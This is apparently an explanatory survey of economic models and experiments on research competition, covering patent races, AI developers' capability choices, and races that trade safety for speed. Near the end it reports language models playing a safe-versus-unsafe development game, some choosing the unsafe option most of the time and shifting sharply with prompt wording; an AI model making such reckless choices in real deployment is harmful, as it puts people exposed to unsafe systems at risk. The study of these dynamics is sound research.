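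Adding firms increases both the variety of research approaches and the duplication of work, or at least reduces neither. Letina connects this to the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have left the Department of Defense with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. Officials worried less about the amount of research, most of which the government paid for anyway, than about losing a different approach.

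### When a patent leaves one winner

Firms may crowd onto one research line even when another is just as promising. Cardon and Sasaki (1998), in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering*, showed that this can happen even if firms learn nothing from each other. Their explanation depends on patents. Two technologies lead to competing products, and only one firm can patent each. If the firms choose different technologies, both have a product and compete from the start. If they choose the same one, only one of them gets the patent, and it has the market to itself until the loser develops the other technology.

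Van Cayseele (2001), in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering Revisited*, sets out the payoffs from choosing the same technology as a rival or a different one. For example, suppose a monopolist earns 100 in each of two periods, two competitors earn 20 each per period, and developing a technology costs 8. Firms that choose different technologies make 40 − 8 = 32 each. If they choose the same one, the winner makes 100 + 20 − 8 = 112, and the loser, which has to pay for a second project, makes 20 − 16 = 4. The average payoff from choosing the same technology is 58, so both firms prefer to cluster. In general, clustering pays when a monopolist earns more than the two competitors combined by more than the cost of a project.

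Van Cayseele objects that the winner could go after the second patent too, so the loser can rely less on winning it. If research is expensive enough, the loser gives up and the winner keeps its monopoly permanently, which makes clustering more attractive. Firms then cluster when research costs are high, whereas Cardon and Sasaki expected them to separate.

Patents can also lead firms to cluster on one technology when a product needs two. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2011) gives an example in which one technology is certain to succeed and the other has an even chance in each of two periods. The finished product is worth 1, and if two firms hold one patent each, they split that value equally. Each firm expects 0.375 if both start on the easy technology. If one firm started on the hard technology instead, it would expect only 0.344, even though the chance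 of finishing the product would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent. Both start on the easy one because the owner of its patent can demand a share from anyone who later solves the hard part.

### Who collects when two firms succeed

Fiercer price competition leads firms to pursue different lines of research in Letina's theory, but the same line in Cardon and Sasaki's. The two results are compatible because the theories make different assumptions about what happens when two firms succeed on the same line. Letina assumes that both can sell the innovation, so firms that pursue the same line risk competing with each other. Cardon and Sasaki assume that the patent lets only one of them sell it, so pursuing the same line postpones competition.

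The example with lines worth 100 and 60 shows how much this matters when the chance of success is 0.5 and only the rule for a double success changes.

| If both succeed on the same line | Expected profit from joining the rival | Expected profit on the other line | Result | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete and neither profits | 25 | 30 | Firms separate | 80 |
| One of them, chosen by lot, gets a patent worth 100 | 37.5 | 30 | Firms cluster | 75 |

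With the patent, both firms pursue the larger line until the chance of success reaches 0.8, compared with 0.4 when they compete. Society also does better with both firms on the larger line when the chance is below 0.4, and with one firm on each line when it is above 0.4. A firm that earns nothing when its rival also succeeds collects only for successes that society would otherwise have missed, so its private return to variety equals the social return. A patent also gives the firm a chance to profit from duplicating its rival's success, so it joins its rival on the larger line too readily. The winner in Dasgupta and Maskin's model has a similar incentive, because it collects the full value of its result even when the runner-up's is almost as good.

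The match between private and social returns depends on the assumption that a firm selling alone captures the full value of its product to buyers. In practice, buyers usually keep some of that value. Gerlach and colleagues find that when buyers do so on Hotelling's street, firms cluster too much if the chance of success is below about 0.77 and separate too much if it is above. Letina finds that firms invest too little in variety in many markets where they sell identical goods. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022) consider projects that differ in how much of their social value the firm keeps. If the firm keeps a larger share of the value from the more profitable project, a merger can help consumers by moving investment to the other one.

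Theories that assume no patents seem to fit most improvements in AI better, because two developers that find similar training methods can usually both sell the resulting models. Under those theories, developers have most reason to pursue the same line of research when each is likely to fail, and to split up the lines where success is fairly reliable. But if a developer believes that the first firm to reach some very advanced capability will gain a lasting lead, it has the incentives of a winner-takes-all race and may join a crowded line it would otherwise avoid.

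### Leaders and laggards

The firms in these theories start level, but in a long race one of them is usually ahead. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. The laggard has little to lose, like a football team that is behind near the end of a match. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a similar contest, in which the laggard takes the risky move even if its average return is poor, while the leader takes it only if that return is high enough.

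An earlier paper, Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), gives a reason for a leader and a laggard to choose different research lines even when neither line is riskier. In its model, two firms with fixed research budgets choose between two paths in each period. If they choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them stays the same. If they choose different paths and each works half the time, the gap has a one-in-four chance of widening and the same chance of narrowing. A leader that is far enough ahead has more to lose from being caught than it can gain by extending its lead, so it wants to choose the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one.

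When the paths are equally good, each firm chooses at random so that its rival cannot predict its choice. When one path is much better, both take it. When one is only slightly better, the leader is more likely to take it and the laggard is more likely to take the worse one. The laggard accepts a lower chance of progress for a chance to close the gap, and on average it falls further behind. A trailing AI developer's unusual research programme may therefore be a sensible gamble, even if the developer agrees that the leader's approach is more promising.

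Cabral warns that having only two firms is important to this result, and compares research to a sailing race. The leader of two boats can protect its position by copying every move of the boat behind, but when there are many boats, those behind may head in different directions, and the leader can't follow them all. A leading AI developer with several rivals close behind has the same difficulty.

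## Formal models of competition between AI developers

In Cabral's model, a leader and a laggard compete on a single scale. AI developers compete on many skills at once, and a developer can lead in coding while it trails in writing. Raman and colleagues model this situation. Each developer divides costly investment among several skills and tries to win as many comparisons with rivals' models as it can.

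### Investing to win comparisons

Take two developers, A and B, and two skills. A invests x₁ in the first skill and x₂ in the second, and its production function turns these into scores a₁ and a₂. B's scores are b₁ and b₂. A's payoff is

w₁·σ(a₁ − b₁) + w₂·σ(a₂ − b₂) − c(x₁ + x₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much each skill counts and add up to 1. The function σ converts a lead in score into a chance of winning the comparison, which is one half for a tie and almost 1 for a large lead. The last term is the cost of A's total investment. With more than two developers, A's win rate is its average against the others. Arena ratings use the same kind of rule within a category, with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

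This rule gives rivals the same reason to improve. The slope of the logistic function is the chance of winning times the chance of losing. If A wins 70 per cent of coding comparisons against B, a small improvement in coding raises A's win rate by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per unit of improvement, and the same improvement by B raises B's win rate equally. When there are only two developers, any difference between them has to come from what an improvement costs each one.

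Raman and colleagues prove that if developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they invest identically and have the same capability profile. If the functions are merely similar, the profiles will be similar too, as long as a small difference doesn't set off a large change in investment. They also prove that persistent differences in cost lead to different capabilities. These differences must last over the whole range of scores that developers might choose, because an advantage that disappears as models improve can't keep their capabilities different. They must also be large enough to produce more than a difference in overall level.

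In one of the paper's examples, which is small enough to check by hand, developers A and B can invest in coding and writing. (The labels are not the paper's.) A developer that invests x in a skill scores ln(1 + x) times its strength in that skill. A has strength 1 in coding and 1/4 in writing, and B has the reverse. The skills count equally, and each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests 1 in its stronger skill and nothing in the other.

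A's coding score is then ln 2, or about 0.69, against B's 0, so A wins two thirds of the coding comparisons. The slope of σ there is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Investing slightly more in coding would earn A 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18 per unit, where the last factor is the extra score per unit. That equals the cost, so A stops investing. Investing in writing would earn it only 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36 per unit, half the cost. A loses two thirds of the writing comparisons and wins half of all comparisons.

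The same arithmetic gives the outcome when the developers have the same strengths. Only the first row of the table is Raman and colleagues' example.

| Strengths (coding / writing) | Each developer invests | Cost to each | Win rate of each | Best available score (coding / writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 / 0.25, B: 0.25 / 1 | 1 in its own strength | 0.06 | 50% | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Both: 1 / 1 | 1.25 in each skill | 0.14 | 50% | 0.81 / 0.81 |
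| Both: 1 / 0.25 | 1.25 in coding | 0.07 | 50% | 0.81 / 0 |

Two developers with strength 1 in both skills are evenly matched in each, so σ has its steepest slope, 1/4. Each invests until 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/(1 + x) equals 1/18, which gives x = 1.25. Under convergence, each therefore spends two and a half times as much as a specialist and still wins half the time. Users gain a little from the extra spending, but these developers also have more talent than the specialists. In the last row, both developers have the specialists' strengths in the same order, which removes that advantage. Neither invests in writing, and users have no good model for it.

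Specialists less lopsided than those in the example also ignore their weaker skill, as long as their strength in it is no more than 1/2. Above that, each starts to invest in both.

Developers with very different technologies can still end up with nearly the same profile, creating a monoculture, because they face the same scoring rule. In another example from the paper, each developer can spend on two inputs, such as expert staff and purchased data. The first input mainly improves writing for one developer, and the second mainly improves it for the other. Writing carries 65 per cent of the weight, so each developer spends its whole budget on the input that most improves its writing. The two developers spend nothing on the same input, but the cosine between their scores is 0.99999.

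### When trailing developers catch up

These equilibria describe a single round of investment. To study whether capability levels converge over time, Raman and colleagues let developers invest repeatedly and keep what they have built. Each developer considers only the current round's payoff. Capability gaps close if returns to investment shrink towards zero as investment accumulates, and if developers' improvements go to the skills in which they trail, in proportion to how far behind they are.

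If a trailing developer closes a fifth of its gap to the frontier in each round while the frontier advances by 1 point, the gap settles at 5 points, because a fifth of 5 is the 1 point that the frontier gains. If the frontier advances by 0.1 points instead, the gap settles at half a point. The developer therefore stays a steady distance behind as long as research raises the frontier at a steady pace, and it converges fully only if the frontier slows almost to a halt.

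Raman and colleagues also show when competition would produce this behaviour. The main requirement is that every kind of investment improves every skill at least somewhat, and helps more when a developer is far behind. A large general training run might meet this requirement. The two specialists don't meet it, because A's investment in coding does nothing for its writing. If they played another round, neither would invest further, and each would stay 0.69 behind in its weaker skill indefinitely.

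The catch-up result is in some tension with the idea that developers can be equally good at different things, because their profiles can't stay distinct once every gap has closed. Crowding and distinct profiles can coexist while the gaps are closing, or permanently if some gaps never close. The paper's leaderboard data show more improvement where developers trail, but they cover only about two and a half years, so they can't establish whether all the gaps will eventually close.

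### Win rates, weights and prices

A win rate doesn't measure the margin of victory, which may matter a great deal to the user. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) examine a developer that enters a market and must divide a fixed total of quality among tasks. For each task, users usually pick the better model.

In one example, the existing model is worth 5 to users on each of two tasks. A newcomer with a total value of 12 to divide between the tasks can offer 6 on both and win 73 per cent of the time, or offer 12 on one and nothing on the other and win only half the time. It therefore spreads its effort, even though, under the same choice rule, users would get a total of about 17 from the two models if it specialised and only 11.5 if it didn't. A weaker newcomer with a total of 8 specialises, because it then wins 48 per cent of the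 time, compared with 27 per cent if it spreads its effort. Competing for win rate therefore pushes strong developers in particular towards being good at everything.

Donahue and Raghavan propose a reward that multiplies each win by the quality of the answer. Under this reward, a newcomer puts everything into one task. The reward resembles revenue when better answers fetch higher prices, which suggests that developers who can charge for quality have more reason to specialise than developers who want votes or market share. But they assume the newcomer can trade quality between tasks one for one, however good it already is at either. If each task had a ceiling, the newcomer would reach it on one task and then move on to the next, so a developer with a large enough budget would still be good at most tasks.

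Developers may also care about their rank rather than their win rate. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that a developer with a competitive model can then gain by entering a copy of it. If five developers have equally good models and chance decides who comes first, entering a model twice raises a developer's chance from one in five to two in six. The copy adds a leaderboard entry without giving users a new choice. Competition for first place can also be unstable. Raman and colleagues find no equilibrium in which developers settle on fixed investments when a tiny lead decides nearly every comparison and returns to investment don't diminish. Evenly matched developers try to edge ahead, and one that has fallen behind gains by overtaking the leader.

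Their theory fixes the skill weights, and its results are quite sensitive to them. In the two-specialist example, the writing specialist stops investing if writing counts for less than about 22 per cent, because it can't earn back the cost of improving its best skill and is too weak at coding to compete there. Whoever sets the weights can therefore remove a developer's reason to differentiate without changing any developer's abilities. In the market as a whole, the weights would depend on what buyers do with the models. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) finds that a small quality advantage with the largest group of users can outweigh everything a platform might gain from smaller groups. In one of its examples, both platforms switch to a strong all-round model once it becomes available, which leaves users worse off overall because the minority lose the model that suited them.

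A single set of weights also doesn't show where buyers disagree. A developer that trails when scored with the average weights could still be the first choice for a hospital or a publisher, and it might do well to look for such customers before trying to raise its average score. Developers in Raman and colleagues' theory can't choose their customers this way, so the theory leaves out one route to differentiation.

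The theory also leaves out prices. The two identical developers in the table each win half the time and lose only the extra investment by being alike. If they also competed on price, they would undercut each other while having higher costs to recover. The theory therefore probably understates the incentive to differ where developers compete on price.

### Customers who compete with one another

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) presents a theory in which users ask AI tools for content and then compete to sell it. Each piece of content has a value, and users who produce the same piece get less than they would alone. An advertising agency, for example, has a reason to avoid the AI model its rivals use, even if that model is the best one available, because the agency may get the same slogan as they do.

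In Raghavan's simplest case, two users can each produce something worth 3 or something worth 2, and they split the value if they produce the same thing. If both always chose the better option, each would get 1.5, and either could gain by switching to the one worth 2. In equilibrium, each chooses at random, picking the better option 80% of the time. Together they produce an average value of 3.6, compared with 3 if both always chose the better option. If each picked it only 60% of the time, the average would be 3.8, the most they can achieve when both use the same strategy. Raghavan proves more generally that additional competitors lead to more variety, but never to more than would be best for everyone, and that the loss from too little variety is at most half of the achievable value.

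To extend the model from users to developers, Raghavan assumes that users can make a tool's answers more or less varied but can't change how it ranks them, so anyone who wants a different ranking has to use a different tool. A tool can therefore be the best choice for a person working alone and still have fewer users than a rival when many people compete. Unless a tool ranks answers perfectly, there is another that would take some of its users once enough of them were competing. So a developer may do better by filling a gap that existing tools leave than by coming closer to the majority's taste. But being different isn't enough, since a tool that copies another's ranking and puts a worthless answer at the top attracts nobody.

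Raghavan tested the idea with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, such as a fish beginning with S. He had six small open-weight models from 2024 play 25 rounds, with up to 15 players, and used a seventh model to judge the answers. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. Players could adjust the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, but not the prompt.

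Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time when it played alone, and Phi-3.5 only 68 per cent. But with enough competitors, players did better with Phi-3.5. Raising Llama's temperature mostly made its wrong answers more varied, whereas Phi could produce a wider range of valid ones. The models tested are older and far weaker than the current frontier, and Raghavan warns against drawing general conclusions about them. The result does show that testing models on single answers can pick the wrong model for a user who needs an unusual answer.

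The argument is persuasive for slogans, fiction and images, where a second copy is worth less, but weak for answers that keep their value however many people receive them. A programmer loses nothing if a stranger gets the same correct bug fix, so AI developers that compete mainly for coding customers have less to gain from this variety. The variety is also in models' outputs, which can differ even when the models have the same capability profiles.

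### Caution as one more quality

A developer may have to cut back on safety to move faster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

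The size of a team's lead limits how cautious it can be and still win. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and it chooses safety s. The second team could win by choosing just under s − 0.2, for an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. To win, the leader must therefore keep s at or below 0.2/e, which is 0.4 if e is 0.5, and 0.2 if e is 1, when losing is worth nothing. Teams with different capabilities need not be equally cautious. But as their capabilities converge, a small sacrifice of safety can change who wins, so the winner's safety falls towards zero. Two teams that are exactly level both choose zero safety.

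*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity without knowing the point at which it would destroy them all. In equilibrium, everyone chooses the same level, even if some value winning much more than others. Whether a level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player, so one careless developer could determine how careful all the others are. The danger arises with only two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

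In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding rivals has the opposite effect, as each new one makes every firm favour speed over safety. The firms are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down as well. Firms' caution therefore rises or falls together, though not necessarily to the same level.

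When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety.

It is uncertain how far rivals would follow a cautious firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three identical laboratories that race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the other two also slow down, but less than the first, so the laboratories end up differing in caution. These durations come from a hypothetical scenario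 with assumed risks, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how real laboratories would respond.

A developer's position in the race can matter as much as the number of rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The paper compares racing with "pacing", in which firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety research once they have caught up with it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing can persist but racing cannot. In between, either can persist, and the firms may be stuck racing although both would be better off pacing.

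Suppose the risk of disaster from racing beyond the safety limit is constant, racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' full speed. Keeping pace with safety research then gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year. Both firms do better by keeping pace if racing beyond the limit would bring disaster at a rate of more than 10 per cent a year.

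Equally capable firms behave alike in either pattern. In the pacing pattern, when one firm is ahead, the trailing firm always races, while the leader may stop and wait. They differ because risk depends only on the more capable firm, so the trailing firm can catch up without adding to it. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, slow detection can keep both firms racing until a disaster occurs.

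Similar technology can also make developers more or less cautious. Choi and colleagues find that firms become more likely to release models too early as their technologies become more alike, if being first brings an advantage. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of the common rule. Immediate publication makes it impossible to be first, whereas firms with similar but private technology can still race for the lead. Actual open releases fall between these two cases, since they usually come after a delay and developers keep some research private.

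## Experiments on rivalry, copying and variety

Rivals who publish what they find may start to work in the same way. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this on a real problem in computational biology in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*.

### Seeing a rival's code

The problem, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identified the gene segments in each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored each program for accuracy and speed. The contest drew 733 members of TopCoder, a site that runs programming contests. The researchers ranked them by skill and randomly assigned each successive three people to three different groups, so the groups were about equally strong. The first group's code stayed private until the two-week contest ended. In the second group, anyone could open a rival's program as soon as it was submitted. The third group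 worked privately for the first week and openly for the second. Three specialists then classified every program by which of ten techniques it used.

| | Code private | Private, then open | Code open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

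Openness reduced effort and variety but produced the best program. Only 14 per cent of the open group took part, compared with 19 per cent of the private group. Participants in the open group also reported less work, about 10 hours instead of 14, and 30 of the 33 spent some of that time reading other people's programs.

Boudreau and Lakhani accept that the open group probably tried fewer approaches partly because it put in less effort and wrote fewer programs. It wrote about five programs for each new approach it tried, while the private group wrote nearly twelve. But the open group's programs were also more concentrated. A standard measure put them at about the level expected if they were divided equally among seven approaches, compared with ten for the private group. Every program in the open group used one of the more promising approaches, judged by the best score anyone achieved with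 it. Copying therefore probably narrowed the search too, by steering people towards approaches that worked.

The top scores were also closer together in the open group, where the 90th percentile was 94 and the winner scored 100. In the private group, the 90th percentile was 47 and the best score was 71. The median barely differed between the groups, so access to good code didn't help everyone.

Each treatment ran only once, so one exceptional contestant could have decided the top score. The mixed group fell between the other two on most measures, which makes a fluke less likely. The top five in the private group shared $1,000 a week, while the top five in the open group shared $500 and the other $500 went to people whose code they credited. Some people may have stayed away from the open group because winning paid less. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that openness would produce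 better solutions elsewhere.

AI developers are more like the private group, whose members could see everyone's scores and rankings but not the code behind them. That group still tried 27 approaches, so a public ranking doesn't by itself push everyone onto a few methods. But every group saw the rankings, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them reduced variety.

It is harder to say how far the result applies to firms that commit billions. Contestants could drop one approach and copy another in an afternoon, but a developer partway through an expensive training run can't. That should slow convergence, though the developer also has far more to lose if an unusual approach fails, which should encourage it to copy. The contest also had a single scoring rule and no buyers, so while it can show rivals converging on a line of research, nobody in it could gain by making a product for different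 customers.

### When a close rival prompts original work

People may also change direction because a rival is doing well, even if they can't see how. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied online contests in which freelance designers compete to create a company's logo. The average contest lasts eight days and attracts 33 designers, who submit 96 designs for a single prize of $250. The company rates designs from one to five stars as they arrive. Designers know what ratings their rivals have received, but not which designs earned them. Gross used image-comparison software to score each new design from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the same designer's earlier work.

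Designers who received their first five-star rating usually followed it with a near copy of the successful design. Their similarity scores rose by about 0.9 relative to designers with only low ratings. If a rival also had five stars, the increase was about half as large. Competition therefore made successful designers more willing to try something new. Near the end of a contest, a five-star designer was most likely to submit original work and keep competing when there was exactly one five-star rival, in which case the probability was 52 per cent. But with three or more such rivals, the chance of giving up approached 70 per cent.

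Gross's explanation is that original work is risky. A designer who is clearly ahead doesn't need to take the risk, and one who faces many strong rivals has too little chance of winning to make it worthwhile. To test whether the risk is worth taking, he hired professional designers to re-rate all 316 five-star designs on a ten-point scale. They rated the original ones higher by around half a standard deviation and disagreed more about them. But the panel saw only designs that the companies had already liked, not the original designs that failed, so its ratings can't show how often originality succeeds.

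The main finding about rivalry is observational and separate from the panel. Gross relied on companies' erratic timing in giving ratings, which meant that some designers learned about a strong rival before their next design and others only afterwards. Designers responded to ratings they had seen, but their choices were unrelated to ratings given later. This makes a causal reading fairly convincing, though less secure than random assignment would. Gross considered a controlled experiment impractical because five-star ratings are rare.

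Gross's measure of originality compares each designer's work with their own earlier work, so it doesn't show whether designers moved away from one another. A designer could abandon a successful idea and produce something much like a rival's. This was unlikely in the logo contests, because designers couldn't tell which rival designs had done well. An AI developer often knows more about what its rivals are doing. Pressure from a close competitor might make it drop its own line of research and take up the competitor's. That switch would count as original by Gross's measure but would reduce variety in the industry.

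The result about giving up is also a poor guide to how large firms behave, because a designer who quits loses only a few hours of work. A developer that has already built data centres and promised investors a leading model may keep going with much worse odds of winning.

### Hotelling's street in the laboratory

Economists have also run experiments on Hotelling's model, in which competitors choose positions along a line. *Hotelling revisits the lab* (Kephart and Friedman, 2025) tested a version with four players and no prices, where theory predicts two pairs, each a quarter of the way in from one end. Players mostly failed to settle into those pairs when they all chose at the same moment in each round, but came much closer when they could move at any time. This kind of clustering seems to require rivals who can respond to each other quickly. AI developers take months to change what a model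 is good at, so they may not form the clusters the theory predicts, even where they don't compete on price.

When two players choose prices as well as positions, theory predicts that they will move apart to avoid a price war. Barreda-Tarrazona, García-Gallego and colleagues (2011), in *An experiment on spatial competition with endogenous pricing*, found that people differentiated less than the theory predicts for players who care only about their average profit. The researchers consider the result compatible with risk aversion. The middle is fairly safe for a player who doesn't know where the rival will go, because at equal prices it always attracts at least half the customers.

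A cautious developer might reason similarly and build a good all-round model before it knows what its rivals will specialise in. But the people in these experiments chose points on a line, knew their customers and paid nothing to reach the point they chose. The experiments test whether people respond to price competition as the theory predicts, but they can't show whether AI buyers' needs vary in anything like the way customers are spread along a line. The case for differentiation depends heavily on whether they do.

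### A race between safe and unsafe development

Two experiments from 2026 use a game about AI development itself, but they study how cautious rivals are, not what their products do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 340 people recruited online completed a race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. They earned points as follows.

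| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Within a round, Unsafe earns a player more than Safe whatever the rival does, and it also moves the player forward faster. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ends, the player in front wins 100 points, or each player gets 50 if they are level.

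The only penalty for Unsafe comes at the end of the race, when the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in it. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a player who wins after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

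The next table shows a player's expected points if neither player ever changes course in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| You / your rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who always choose Safe earn more than twice as much as two who always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe once can beat a rival who never does. Doing so carries only a 7 per cent chance of a setback and brings an expected 103 points. Each player therefore has a strong reason to be slightly less careful than the other.

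After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time when it was 10 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. A separate test of people's attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, so the ones they found need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

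The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round, and players in the same pair tended to be similarly reckless overall. This resembles Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' theoretical result that firms' caution rises and falls together.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

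Another possible explanation is that some trailing players chose Unsafe because they expected to lose, not because they were trying to catch up. Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without any danger. A trailing AI developer has no such protection, because its model can cause harm whether or not it is the best one available.

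The prize in this race was worth £2, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. In a real AI race, much of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. The experiment is some evidence that rivals copy each other's risk-taking even when they bear the risk themselves, but it can't show how much safety a firm would give up to win a market worth billions.

### Language models in the same race

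In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. They compared the first five rounds of 60 records from each model with those of the 340 human records. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human average.

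A clustering program sorted the human and model records into eleven patterns of play and left 13 per cent ungrouped. Human records appeared in all eleven patterns, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its records fitting no pattern.

Each model was thus fairly predictable, but the models differed widely from one another. If many companies let the same model make such decisions, their choices would probably be more alike than those of human managers, but if they used models from different developers, some would be much more reckless than others. This is some evidence against monoculture in behaviour. Raghavan's Scattergories test similarly found that models differ in the range of answers they can give.

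The comparison with people is a little unfair because it sets 340 different individuals against repeated runs of one model with the same instructions. One person playing 60 times might look just as repetitive. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison were not given that test and may have done better.

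A model's level of caution also depended on the prompt. In further tests, the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in every model tested this way. Among the human players, the most and least cautious differed by only about five points.

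## Evidence from earlier technology races

In 1977 the drug company Squibb patented the first ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers blood pressure. Nine firms patented drugs of the same type over the next eight years, according to Gilbert's survey of research on competition and innovation. These firms may have copied Squibb, but they could also have reached the same idea independently by reading the same research on the enzyme that these drugs block. Or they may have wanted to sell to the same large group of patients.

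If several AI developers turn to coding agents in the same year, an outsider could explain it in the same three ways: copying, a shared opportunity or shared buyers. One firm's change of plan will alter what the others do if they are copying it, but not if they are all responding to the same science or the same customers. Firms influence each other and outside events affect them all, so a correlation between their choices isn't enough to tell who influenced whom. Economists call a version of this difficulty the reflection problem.

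Shared science and shared buyers tend to push rivals towards the same choice, which is easily mistaken for copying. They are less likely to make rivals seem to be avoiding one another. Evidence that firms chose to differ therefore deserves more trust than equally careful evidence that they copied each other.

### Drug firms and shared science

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) draws on unusually detailed data for separating the explanations. Ten drug companies provided confidential records of their spending on individual research programmes, such as ACE inhibitors, over more than 17 years. A programme is roughly a line of research, so the records show where rivals put their effort as well as how much they spent.

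Cockburn later explained the test in a chapter of *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Sussex and Marchant, 1999). If drug research were like the Klondike gold rush, news of a find would draw everyone at once, and each nugget a rival dug up would leave fewer for the rest. To distinguish firms responding to the same news from firms copying each other, the researchers looked for events that opened a new opportunity for everyone. One method was to track the 100 most cited life-science papers each year.

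The study found that spending on a programme was only weakly correlated across firms, and that the correlation disappeared after accounting for technological opportunity. The best predictor of a firm's spending was what it had spent the year before. Rivals' discoveries didn't use up the opportunities. A firm whose competitors produced 10 per cent more important patents per research dollar than average produced about 2 per cent more itself, probably because knowledge spread between them.

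The weak correlation between rivals' spending is good evidence against simple tit-for-tat, in which a firm moves money into a research line because its rival did, but it doesn't rule out subtler strategy. Gilbert points out that the firms may already have adjusted to one another, so that their spending changed only when something affected them all. Cockburn adds that a firm may give up when a rival is too far ahead, which would also weaken the correlation. The study covers drug discovery but not the later trials, where firms may behave differently.

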